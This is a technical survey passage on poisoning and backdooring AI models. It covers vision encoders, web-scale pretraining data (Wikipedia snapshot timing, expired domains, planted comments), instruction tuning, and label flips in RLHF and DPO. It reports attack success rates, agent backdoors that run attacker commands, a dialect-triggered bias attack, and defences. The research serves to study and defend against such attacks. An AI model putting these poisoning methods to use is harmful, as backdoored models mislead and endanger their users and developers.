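Most developers download an encoder and never see its training data. They also face model poisoning, the release of a sabotaged model, which *BadCLIP++* (2026) treats as a second practical route for attacking encoders like CLIP. Liu and Zhang (2025) tested this route in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* by tampering with encoders that chatbots use to interpret images. Whenever the trigger was present, the chatbots described things that were not in the picture.

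Fine-tuning the whole encoder on clean data used to remove backdoors fairly well. One earlier attack's success rate fell from 99% to zero when the victim updated every layer. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that stays inactive until the victim fine-tunes the released encoder. It succeeded up to 97% of the time in tests that included versions of CLIP and DINOv2. The attacker has to anticipate the victim's task well enough to collect similar images. Of the seven defences tested, six either failed to remove the backdoor reliably or damaged the model's accuracy, and the seventh works only on CLIP.

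Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Defense*, propose a check that needs neither labels nor the original training data. It relies on the tendency of large, independently trained encoders to represent the same images as similar. The defender runs each image through the suspect encoder and through trusted ones such as DINOv2 and CLIP. A small network trained on clean images then scores how well the encoders' features fit together, and a poor fit suggests a trigger. The method worked against more than ten attacks, and it can also use the trusted features to estimate what the suspect encoder should have produced.

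The check works only if the trusted encoders do not share the fault. That is a reasonable assumption when one supplier has tampered with one model. It is weaker for poisoned web data, because different developers collect many of the same pages. The birthday-cake pattern appeared in two models trained by different groups.

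## Poisoned text in language-model pretraining and instruction tuning

Language models learn from much of the same web as image encoders, but their labels are the next tokens in the text instead of captions, so anyone who publishes text online supplies labels. If the model assigns probability p to the correct next token, the loss is −log p, and training increases p.

An attacker plants a backdoor in a language model by publishing pages that contain the trigger followed by the output the attacker wants. Ordinary pages rarely contain the trigger, so little else in the training data affects what the model learns to produce after it.

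### Getting text into the training data

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could reliably get chosen content into popular datasets. Wikipedia's editors often revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the site, which permanently keep any edit that was live when the software copied the article. The software copies articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could usually use the timing of earlier snapshots to predict when it would reach an article to within about 30 minutes.

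"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of the articles in a snapshot of English Wikipedia. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The researchers calculated these figures from the edit history and made no edits. In practice, Wikipedia would probably ban anyone who tried to edit so many articles. It could also copy articles into the snapshot in random order, or delay the snapshot's release and apply corrections made in the meantime. The researchers estimated that extending the time for corrections from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

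Attackers can also poison image datasets published as lists of links by buying expired web domains that the links point to. For $60 a year, Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of images. Dataset publishers can prevent this by including a fingerprint of each original file, so that users can discard files that have changed. Six datasets adopted this defence, but it can waste much of the data. Only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million images still online from one older dataset matched the originals.

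Buying domains works less well for text. Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that stores the pages themselves, so a new owner can only influence future crawls.

Website comments are another way in. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how often a planted comment would reach a training set built like Olmo 3's. Of 181,857 crawled pages, 3.4% had a comment section. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments inserted there, and 5.5% of those then survived filtering. The overall probability is

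0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

An attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the data, counting every page without a comment section as a failed attempt. An attacker who skipped those pages would need only about 6,300 comments, if the sites accepted them and the crawler collected the pages.

These figures come from a simulation in which the researchers inserted comments into stored copies of web pages. They also tested online advertisements, which failed because the text extracted from a page omits them. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training. In the simulation, rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims that favoured one company over another.

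### Telling an attempt from an effect

To look for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison two image datasets, Carlini and colleagues searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one match in one dataset, a domain reseller showing advertisements, and none among the few thousand domains they sampled from the other. They knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, but their search could not have detected planted text.

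A campaign that fills the web with pages meant for AI crawlers shows intent to influence models, but not that it changed one. A chatbot repeating the campaign's claims is weak evidence of a change, because it may have found the pages through a web search while answering. Stronger evidence would come from finding the pages in the training data and comparing the model with one trained without them. Outsiders can rarely do this because they need access to the training data and enough computing power to train a second model.

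### Early experiments with a fixed share

To measure the effect directly, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned their own models in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on 100 billion tokens each, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens to test four attacks. They then trained the models on clean example answers and clean preference pairs, as a developer would when building a chatbot.

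| Goal | Needs a trigger? | Result after the later training |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish (denial of service) | Yes | Survived, affecting up to 100% of answers |
| Repeat the user's private prompt | Yes | Survived, and was stronger in larger models |
| Favour one product or false fact over another | No | Survived as a consistent bias |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |

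The gibberish attack also persisted when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. The attack on safety training still often made the models produce incoherent text when the trigger appeared. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may not have been capable enough to learn the intended behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could poison 0.1% of the pretraining data through Wikipedia alone. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their dataset, so poisoning 6.5% of it would poison about 0.27% of the whole. But Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in the collection behind Olmo 3, so the same attack would poison about 0.004% of them, which is still hundreds of thousands of articles. The threat therefore depends on whether an attacker needs a certain share of the data or a certain number of documents. Zhang and colleagues could not determine which, because they trained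 all their models on the same amount of text.

### A nearly constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied the amount of clean text while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using training compute efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. They tested each of these eight combinations of model size and text amount with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, and ran each test three times, for a total of 72 models.

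Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 corresponded to noticeably broken text.

With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The attack failed with 100, so the threshold in this experiment lies between 100 and 250. Models of different sizes learned the backdoor at similar points in training, after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents.

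The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The table shows their share of different training sets, and how many documents an attacker would need to match their share of the 600-million-parameter model's training set. The last row is calculated from the size of Olmo 3's pretraining set, since nobody has run this experiment at that scale.

| Training set | Clean tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed at a constant share |
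|---|---|---|---|
| 600-million-parameter model | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 13-billion-parameter model | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |
| Olmo 3 | 5.9 trillion | 0.000007% | 123,000 |

If the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays constant as the training set grows, collecting more web text makes a developer easier to attack, because the attacker has more places to put those documents. Carlini and Terzis had seen a similar pattern with false image captions. The number might stay constant because larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text.

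Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save computing time, they resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model from a checkpoint halfway through its original training. They poisoned between 0.1% and 5% of the new examples. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell in the same batch, perhaps because the model then had fewer training steps in which to learn the behaviour.

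The constant count applies to backdoors and should not be extended to general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how corrupted pretraining text affects a model's predictions on clean text. They found that the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly follows

Δ ≈ C εᵃ,

where ε is the poisoning rate and C and a are fitted constants. A simple model of training gives a = 2. A small share of bad data shifts the weights in proportion to ε, and near the best weights the loss grows with the square of the shift. Halving the share would then cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues suggest that this happens because rare examples carry much of what a model learns. In either case, more clean text dilutes general damage, whereas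 it did little to weaken the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

### What later training removes

A backdoor that works at the end of pretraining may no longer work when the model reaches users, because developers train the model further. Souly and colleagues took the models they had backdoored to switch into German and continued pretraining them on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor weakened slowly. The rate depended on how the poison had been distributed, but they could not find a clear rule relating the two.

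Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much better. Souly and colleagues treated answering in German as a stand-in for harmful behaviour and trained the poisoned model to answer German questions in English. About 2,000 such examples brought the attack success rate close to zero. This resembles safety training, in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests without needing to know the trigger. Such training would protect less against a behaviour the developer had not thought to train against.

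Souly and colleagues did not put their gibberish backdoor through a realistic sequence of later training, and they explicitly left open whether such backdoors survive instruction and preference training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* nevertheless cites their study as evidence that they do. Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence on gibberish backdoors, because their models went through both stages.

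The comment study tested a subtler change, a preference for one company over its competitor. Instruction tuning on clean data left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% in one with 709 million. Planted opinions may therefore fade more in larger models, though the models tested were all far smaller than current chatbots.

### From gibberish to harmful commands

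Making a model produce gibberish is an easy goal for a poisoning attack, because the model only has to stop making sense. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the 250-document result does not prove that the same number of documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested a more harmful behaviour in agents, which are language models that can run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor makes the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so the same command gives them lasting control over the user's machine.

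The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to teach the models to follow instructions, prefer safe answers and complete command-line tasks. One trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was a company's name in a file path, which could appear on that company's computers without further action by the attacker.

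The table shows how often the final agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts at the same request. The success rate for a single attempt is lower, but an attacker may need only one success.

| Model size | Rare string | Company name in a file path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

Clean models never produced the command, and the poisoned models almost never produced it without the trigger. The poisoned models also did as well as clean models on ordinary tasks.

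The results above come from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if describing how a system works. Documents that instead showed sample conversations with the malicious command were far less effective. With these, the file-path attack succeeded on only 3.2% of requests in the largest model. The researchers suggest that later training easily overwrites a pattern of response but leaves in place a false fact that the model can still act on. Ordinary prose is also harder for defenders to filter out than sample conversations.

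These results show that a harmful backdoor can survive clean later training, but they don't show that 250 documents are enough, since a rate of 0.1% amounts to about 500,000 documents here. The researchers also tested lower rates in the largest model, using the rare string and one training run per rate. Success fell from 20.0% at the 0.1% rate to 0.8% at 0.01%. It was 1.4% with 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, and the small rise is probably noise.

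Those 2,500 short documents contained about 500,000 tokens, not much more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Souly and colleagues' documents reliably made models produce gibberish, but the 2,500 documents had only a slight effect. The comparison is imperfect because the agents went through much more clean training before the test. All three agents also saw the same amount of pretraining text, so the experiment cannot show whether the number of documents needed for this behaviour stays constant as the training set grows.

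### Poisoned answers in instruction tuning

An attacker who can submit examples to a public instruction dataset can supply wrong answers as labels, or correct ones chosen to mislead.

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, compared the two. They wanted a model to treat any text that mentioned a certain name as positive, even hostile text. They trained models on ten sentiment and toxicity tasks with about 500 examples each, and added poisoned examples to five of the tasks. They tested the models on 13 other tasks.

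With 100 poisoned examples, wrong labels made the model misclassify 92.8% of negative texts containing the name. With correct labels, the rate was 55.6%, rising to 77.6% with 400 examples. The wrong-label examples were strongly negative texts marked positive, which taught the model to give the name more weight than everything else in the text. The correct-label examples were positive texts that mentioned the name often but that another model classified as negative. These clean-label examples are less effective, but relabeling would not fix them because their labels are already correct.

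Larger models were more vulnerable to this attack. The 3-billion-parameter model's misclassification rate was more than double that of the 770-million-parameter model. This pattern did not hold when Wan and colleagues tried to make models fail at any task involving the name. In that test, average scores fell by 36.9 points in the smallest model and 25.0 in the largest, which had 11 billion parameters. The attack barely affected other tasks when they put 756 poisoned examples into only two tasks, but it did much more damage when they spread the same number over 36.

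Wan and colleagues found two partial defences. The first is to train a model briefly, then remove the examples it fits worst. Removing 6.3% of the training set eliminated half of the poisoned examples. After retraining, the misclassification rate fell from 92.8% to 35.2%, and ordinary accuracy fell by 3.0%. The initial training is brief because a model trained for longer also fits the poisoned examples. After six passes through the data, the developer would have to discard 53.2% of the training set to remove half of them. The second defence is to stop training early. After two passes instead of ten, the attack succeeded 21.4% of the time, and accuracy was 4.5% lower.

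The tests in 2023 did not establish whether 100 poisoned examples would still be enough in a much larger dataset. Souly and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, on datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, with some examples poisoned to make it switch to German after a trigger. In all three datasets, the attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

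They found the same pattern when they trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. In one test, 100 poisoned examples among 1,000 made the model comply with 96% of these requests, but it still refused harmful requests without the trigger.

The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the training settings and the order of the data. For GPT-3.5-turbo, raising the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights, reduced the number from 90 to 20. When all the poison came first in Llama's training, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought attack success close to zero. When the poison came last, 100 poisoned examples were enough but 20 were not. Twenty had been enough at the start of training, before the clean examples, and Souly and colleagues could not explain the difference.

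### A dialect as the trigger

A trigger can also be a way of writing, such as a dialect. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) paired prompts in African American Vernacular English with answers that expressed racist stereotypes. They mixed these examples into ordinary instruction data and fine-tuned two small Llama models on the result. They then tested the models on the same prompts in this dialect and in Standard American English. The table shows toxicity scores from an automatic classifier, where higher scores mean more toxic answers.

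| Poisoned examples | Total examples (approx.) | 1B model, African American English | 1B model, Standard English | 3B model, African American English | 3B model, Standard English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 4,000 | 23.8 | 11.5 | 35.1 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 16.6 | 0.4 |
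| 100 | 15,000 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 15,000 | 66.1 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The highest scores all came from prompts in African American English, so the harm fell mainly on people who write in that dialect. Abbas and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more susceptible, but their results don't support this well. With 200 poisoned examples among 15,000, the smaller model scored 66.1 and the larger one 2.4. The larger model's score also fell when the number of poisoned examples in that dataset rose from 50 to 100. Each setting has only one score, so an effect of size is hard to distinguish from variation between training runs.

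Abbas and colleagues also had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, check the answers for ten racial stereotypes. It found stereotypes even in polite answers that the toxicity classifier had given low scores. It flagged 72% of the answers from the larger model trained on 4,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned. The poisoned models also answered requests that the original models had refused, using racial slurs that did not appear in the poisoned examples.

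It is less certain that the dialect itself caused the change, because Abbas and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same racist answers paired with Standard English prompts. Some of the effect could come from training on racist answers in general, which may have weakened the models' safety training. The smaller model's toxicity on Standard English prompts also rose, from 0.3 to 11.5, when 200 of its 4,000 examples were poisoned.

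## How one flipped preference moves a reward model or policy

In preference training, the stage after instruction tuning, an attacker can again flip labels without writing any text. For simple models, one can calculate exactly how much each flip changes what the model learns.

### Turning preferences into rewards

A reward model gives each answer a score. Developers commonly train it using the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often raters prefer one answer to the other. For a prompt x and answers A and B,

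P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) ÷ [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)).

Here r(x, A) is the score, or reward, of answer A, and σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, raters split evenly. If A scores 1 point higher, 73% of raters prefer it, and if A scores 2 points higher, 88% do.

Training looks for scores that make the recorded preferences likely. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it, the loss for one pair is

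−log σ(m), with m = r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋),

where y₊ is the answer marked as better, y₋ is the other answer, and m is the margin between their scores. A margin of 2 gives a loss of 0.13. If an attacker flips the label, the margin becomes −2 and the loss becomes 2.13. The increase is exactly 2, and the same rule holds for every margin:

−log σ(−m) = −log σ(m) + m.

A flip therefore adds the original margin to the loss, which gives training a reason to reduce that margin.

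The usual reward model is a language model with an extra linear layer that outputs a single number. If the developer trains only that layer, the rest of the network acts as a frozen encoder. The reward is then a weighted sum of features, w·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is the list of features for a prompt and answer, and w is the list of weights. The margin is w·d, where

d = φ(x, y₊) − φ(x, y₋)

is the difference between the two answers' features. Swapping the answers turns d into −d. A reward model of this kind is therefore a linear classifier whose inputs are feature differences, and flipping a preference is the same as flipping a label in an ordinary classifier.

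### Forty flips among 100,000 labels

Suppose that in 100 comparisons the two answers are identical except that one of them recommends a certain brand. Raters prefer the answer with the brand in 70 cases. If w is the reward model's weight for recommending the brand, the total loss is

−70 log σ(w) − 30 log σ(−w).

This is lowest when σ(w) = 0.7, so w = log(0.7 ÷ 0.3) = 0.85. An attacker who flips k of the 70 favourable labels changes the weight to log((70 − k) ÷ (30 + k)).

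| Labels flipped | Labels for the brand | Labels against | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 60 | 40 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 30 | 40 | 60 | −0.41 |
| 40 | 30 | 70 | −0.85 |

Twenty flips remove the preference and forty reverse it.

Now suppose these 100 comparisons are part of a dataset of 100,000, and none of the others involves the brand. In each of the others, the brand feature is the same for both answers, so w does not affect the loss. The best value of w is therefore unchanged, and forty flips still reverse it, although they are only 0.04% of all labels.

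The attack would be hard to detect from overall accuracy. The original reward model matches the clean labels on 70 of the 100 brand comparisons and the poisoned one on 30, but accuracy across all 100,000 comparisons falls by only 0.04 percentage points.

### From rewards to a policy

Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, written π, because it gives each possible answer a probability. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model and then adjusts the policy to maximise

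average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The reference policy π_ref is usually the model as it was after instruction tuning. The KL divergence here measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference, and β sets the penalty for moving. The best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β).

Suppose the reference policy considers the two answers in a brand comparison equally likely. If β is 1, a weight of 0.85 makes the answer with the brand more likely by 7 to 3, and forty flips change the odds to 3 to 7. If β is 0.1, the same flips change the odds from about 4,800 to 1 in favour of the brand to 4,800 to 1 against. A small β turns a moderate preference into near certainty, whether it came from raters or an attacker. These odds assume that training reaches the exact optimum, which it may not do in practice.

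Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the formula for the best policy in reverse. If π is the best policy for some reward, that reward must be β log(π(y | x) ÷ π_ref(y | x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when one compares two answers. Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

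−log σ( β log[π(y₊ | x) ÷ π_ref(y₊ | x)] − β log[π(y₋ | x) ÷ π_ref(y₋ | x)] ).

Suppose β is 1, and training has doubled the probability of the better answer and halved that of the worse one. The margin is log 2 + log 2 = 1.39, and the loss is 0.22. Flipping the label would raise the loss to 1.61, again an increase of exactly the margin.

### The same shift at every point in training

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out what this means for an attacker who flips labels in a fixed preference dataset. They studied log-linear policies, in which the probability of an answer is proportional to exp(θ·ψ(x, y)). The features ψ(x, y) are fixed, and DPO trains the weights θ. For these policies, the margin is β(θ − θ_ref)·d, where θ_ref is the reference policy's weights and d is again the difference between the two answers' features.

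Training updates the weights using the gradient, the list of the loss's slopes with respect to each weight. Flipping a preference adds the margin to the loss, so it changes the gradient by βd. This change does not depend on the weights θ, so it is the same throughout training.

For example, suppose the policy gives the honest label a probability of 90%. The gradient from that label is scaled by 0.1, because the policy has nearly learned it. If an attacker flips the label, the gradient reverses direction and is scaled by 0.9, so the total change in the scaling factor is 1. If the policy gives the honest label only 60%, the factors are 0.4 and 0.6, and the total change is still 1.

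An attacker who knows the features can therefore calculate the effect of every flip before training begins. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi used a similar property to attack linear classifiers, but their attacker watched the training and chose new flips at each step. A defender can do the same calculation. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses it to remove or downweight the comparisons whose flips would have the largest effect.

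Suppose the attacker wants training to end at the target weights θ†. Let g be the gradient of the clean loss at θ†, summed over the dataset. It measures how strongly the honest labels pull away from the target. Training settles at θ† if the flips cancel this pull, which requires

sum of βd over the flipped comparisons = −g.

The attacker has one fixed vector for each comparison and must find a subset, preferably a small one, whose vectors add up to −g. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the number of comparisons. But NP-hardness describes only the worst case, so a particular dataset may still be easy to attack, and an attacker may accept a policy close to the target.

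### How many flips an attacker needs

Yang and colleagues also proved a minimum number of flips. They assume that each answer's feature vector has a length of at most 1, so two answers differ by at most 2 and one flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β. Cancelling g exactly therefore takes at least

‖g‖ ÷ (2β)

flips, where ‖g‖ is the length of g.

In the brand example, β times the policy's brand weight, measured relative to the reference, replaces w. At the target of −0.85, the 70 favourable labels each pull towards the brand with a strength of 0.7β, and the 30 unfavourable labels each pull away from it with a strength of 0.3β. The total is 49β − 9β = 40β. The formula gives a minimum of 20 flips, but the attack needs 40, because the formula allows for answers that differ by 2 and these differ by only 1.

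A smaller β makes each flip weaker, and Yang and colleagues note that canceling a given g may then take more flips. But in this example, the smaller β also shrinks g by the same factor, so the number of flips stays at 40.

Real features may also be longer than the formula assumes. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, β was 1 and the largest shift from a single flip was about 3.47, so the formula for that data would need to divide ‖g‖ by 3.47 instead of 2.

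The directions of the shifts matter too, because shifts that point in different directions add up to less. Ten shifts of length 1 have a combined length of 10 if they all point the same way, but only 3.2 if they are at right angles. Yang and colleagues proved that K flips cannot shift the gradient by more than

B × √(K + μK(K − 1)),

where B is the length of the largest single shift and μ measures how closely the two most similar shifts align, from 0 for right angles to 1 for the same line. In a random sample of 401 comparisons from a public dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, μ was 0.81. Ten flips with shifts of length 1 could then move the gradient by at most 9.1. In a sample chosen to contain dissimilar comparisons, μ was 0.26 and the limit was 5.8. The brand example is the best case for an attacker, because all 100 comparisons lie along the same line.

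If ‖g‖ is above the limit for K flips, no attack with K flips can reach the target exactly. This guarantee covers only the chosen target, and other harmful policies might be easier to produce.

Yang and colleagues offer two methods for choosing flips. The first treats the task as finding the nearest point in a lattice, with a penalty that discourages unnecessary flips and using the same flip more than once. It becomes slow as the number of comparisons grows. The second, a greedy method, repeatedly picks the flip whose shift lines up best with what remains to be cancelled, and stops when it is close enough to the target or runs out of flips.

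To test the two methods, the researchers planted seven flips among 50 comparisons, calculated the target those flips would produce, and had each method look for them. The features came from a frozen copy of DistilBERT, a small language model. In a side-by-side test, both methods found all seven flips, the lattice method in 0.69 seconds and the greedy method in about 0.0001 seconds. A solution always existed because the target came from known flips, but one may not exist when an attacker starts from a policy they want.

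In other runs, the lattice method missed many of the planted flips, but retraining on its choices produced nearly the same policy. Yang and colleagues attribute this, tentatively, to training on so few comparisons. In larger datasets, two different sets of flips can produce exactly the same reward model, and an attacker can exploit the cause.

### Different flips, same reward model

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, start from an attack that already works and look for a cheaper one that teaches the same rewards. Suppose there are N comparisons and n fixed features. For comparison i, let dᵢ be the first answer's features minus the second's, and let tᵢ be the share of raters who preferred the first answer. Using the rule that a flip adds the margin to the loss, one can write the total loss as

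−w·(t₁d₁ + … + t_N d_N) − [log σ(−w·d₁) + … + log σ(−w·d_N)].

The labels appear only in the first sum, t₁d₁ + … + t_N d_N, which is a list of n numbers. Any two sets of labels that give the same n numbers have the same loss for every w, so they lead to the same reward model.

The brand example has only one feature, so it makes no difference which 40 of the 70 favourable labels the attacker flips. With more features, the attacker can sometimes replace several flips with one. Suppose raters preferred a more polite answer in one comparison, a longer answer in another, and one that was both more polite and longer in a third. If the differences are equal, flipping the third label has exactly the same effect as flipping the other two.

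Let aᵢ be the change that the original attack makes to tᵢ, and cᵢ the change that the cheaper attack would make. The attacker chooses the cᵢ to minimise

|c₁| + … + |c_N|

so that c₁d₁ + … + c_N d_N = a₁d₁ + … + a_N d_N,

and every tᵢ + cᵢ stays between 0 and 1.

This is a convex optimisation problem, and with this measure of cost it is a linear program, which standard software can solve. It avoids the difficulty of Yang and colleagues' subset problem by allowing fractional changes, such as changing 30% of a label. If only one person rates each comparison, the attacker has to round every change to a full flip or none, and the attack no longer gives exactly the same reward model. In tests on artificial data with many more comparisons than features, the error from rounding was about a tenth of the attack's effect.

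The number of flips an attacker can avoid depends on how many more comparisons there are than features. With 160,800 comparisons and 3,072 features, the labels can change in at least 157,728 independent ways without affecting the reward model, as long as the shares stay between 0 and 1. Each extra feature adds a condition that an attack with fewer flips must meet. Kusaka and colleagues proved that adding features to a fixed set never reduces the number of flips needed to reach the same target.

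They measured the savings on RLHFPoison, an existing attack that flips 5% of labels to make a model write longer answers. The features came from three language models.

| Dataset | Model | Features | Comparisons per feature | Reduction in flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (73,907 pairs) | Llama-2-13b | 5,120 | 14 | 8.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-7b | 4,096 | 18 | 10.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 3,072 | 24 | 13.4% |
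| HH-RLHF (160,800 pairs) | Llama-2-13b | 5,120 | 31 | 20.0% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-7b | 4,096 | 39 | 29.8% |
| HH-RLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 3,072 | 52 | 30.4% |

The reduction in flips grew with the number of comparisons per feature in every case. The largest reduction was from about 8,040 flips to about 5,600. A third dataset had 3,820 pairs, and Kusaka and colleagues used about 3,060 of them for training and the rest for testing. Even the smallest model had more features than there were training pairs, and there was no reduction in flips.

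These reductions in the number of flips apply to one particular attack. The program searches for the fewest flips that reproduce a given reward model, but an attacker who wants longer answers doesn't need that exact model. A different one might have the same effect on length with fewer flips.

### Adding comparisons instead of flipping them

An attacker who can't change existing labels may still be able to submit new comparisons. This takes more poisoned examples, because a flip moves a vote from one side to the other, while a new comparison only adds a vote. In the brand example, bringing the weight to 0 takes 40 new comparisons instead of 20 flips, and bringing it to −0.85 takes about 133 instead of 40.

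In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) proved upper bounds on how many comparisons an attacker would have to add to teach a model a chosen policy. The bounds cover both RLHF and DPO, and they grow in proportion to the size of the clean dataset. Yang and colleagues cite the result as showing that the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs scales with the original dataset.

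The proof gives an upper limit, which shows how many comparisons are enough for an attack, but an attack that needs fewer may exist. Nika and colleagues also proved a lower limit for DPO, but it subtracts the size of the clean dataset, so when that dataset is large, the limit is negative and doesn't exclude any attack size.

A strict rule of proportion would also contradict the brand example, where the attack costs the same whether the dataset has 100,000 comparisons or a million. The formula behind one of the upper limits explains the difference. For a linear reward model with target weights w†, an attacker can succeed by adding about

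|w†·g| ÷ 0.278

identical comparisons, where g is now the gradient of the clean reward-model loss at w†. In the brand example, w† is −0.85 and g has a length of 40, so 122 comparisons are enough. This is fewer than 133 because the formula lets the attacker write answers that differ more strongly in the brand feature.

The number of comparisons an attacker must inject or flip grows with the amount of clean data relevant to the attacker's goal, because the size of the clean dataset matters only through w†·g. Doubling the number of honest brand comparisons, with the same 70% in favour, doubles g and so doubles the number the attacker needs. Adding 900,000 comparisons about other subjects leaves g unchanged. The proportional limits cover the worst case for the attacker, in which every clean comparison pulls against the target.

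If no clean comparison involves the feature, the only limit on how far added comparisons move its weight is the penalty that developers often place on large weights. With a penalty of w² ÷ 2, three added comparisons could move the weight from 0 to −0.85. Similarly, clean examples don't directly counteract a backdoor trigger that never appears in them. This may help explain why the number of poisoned examples needed for some backdoors stayed nearly constant as Souly and colleagues added clean text.

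Nika and colleagues also concluded that DPO resists poisoning better than RLHF when the target policy is far from the reference policy. But this comparison relies on the same lower limit, so it is also uninformative when the clean dataset is large enough.

### Where real language models differ

In the brand example, the other 99,900 comparisons are unrelated to the brand feature. Features inside a language model rarely separate so neatly, and even weak connections can add up. Suppose each of the other comparisons also differs by 0.1 in the brand feature, in a random direction, and is otherwise a close call. A comparison resists changes to the weight in proportion to the square of its difference, so each of these resists only a hundredth as much as a brand comparison. But there are about a thousand times as many of them, so their combined resistance is about ten times as strong. Forty flips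 would then move the weight by roughly 0.15 instead of 1.7. An attack with so few flips therefore needs a feature that is nearly absent from the rest of the data.

Developers often train the whole network, so the features change during training. Yang and colleagues show that the effect of a flip on the DPO gradient still has an exact formula, but it depends on the model's current weights. The attacker can choose flips that would cancel the gradient at the target, but a neural network's loss can have many points where the gradient is zero, and training may settle at a different one. With a separate reward model, the attacker also has to predict how reinforcement learning will turn the altered rewards into a policy.

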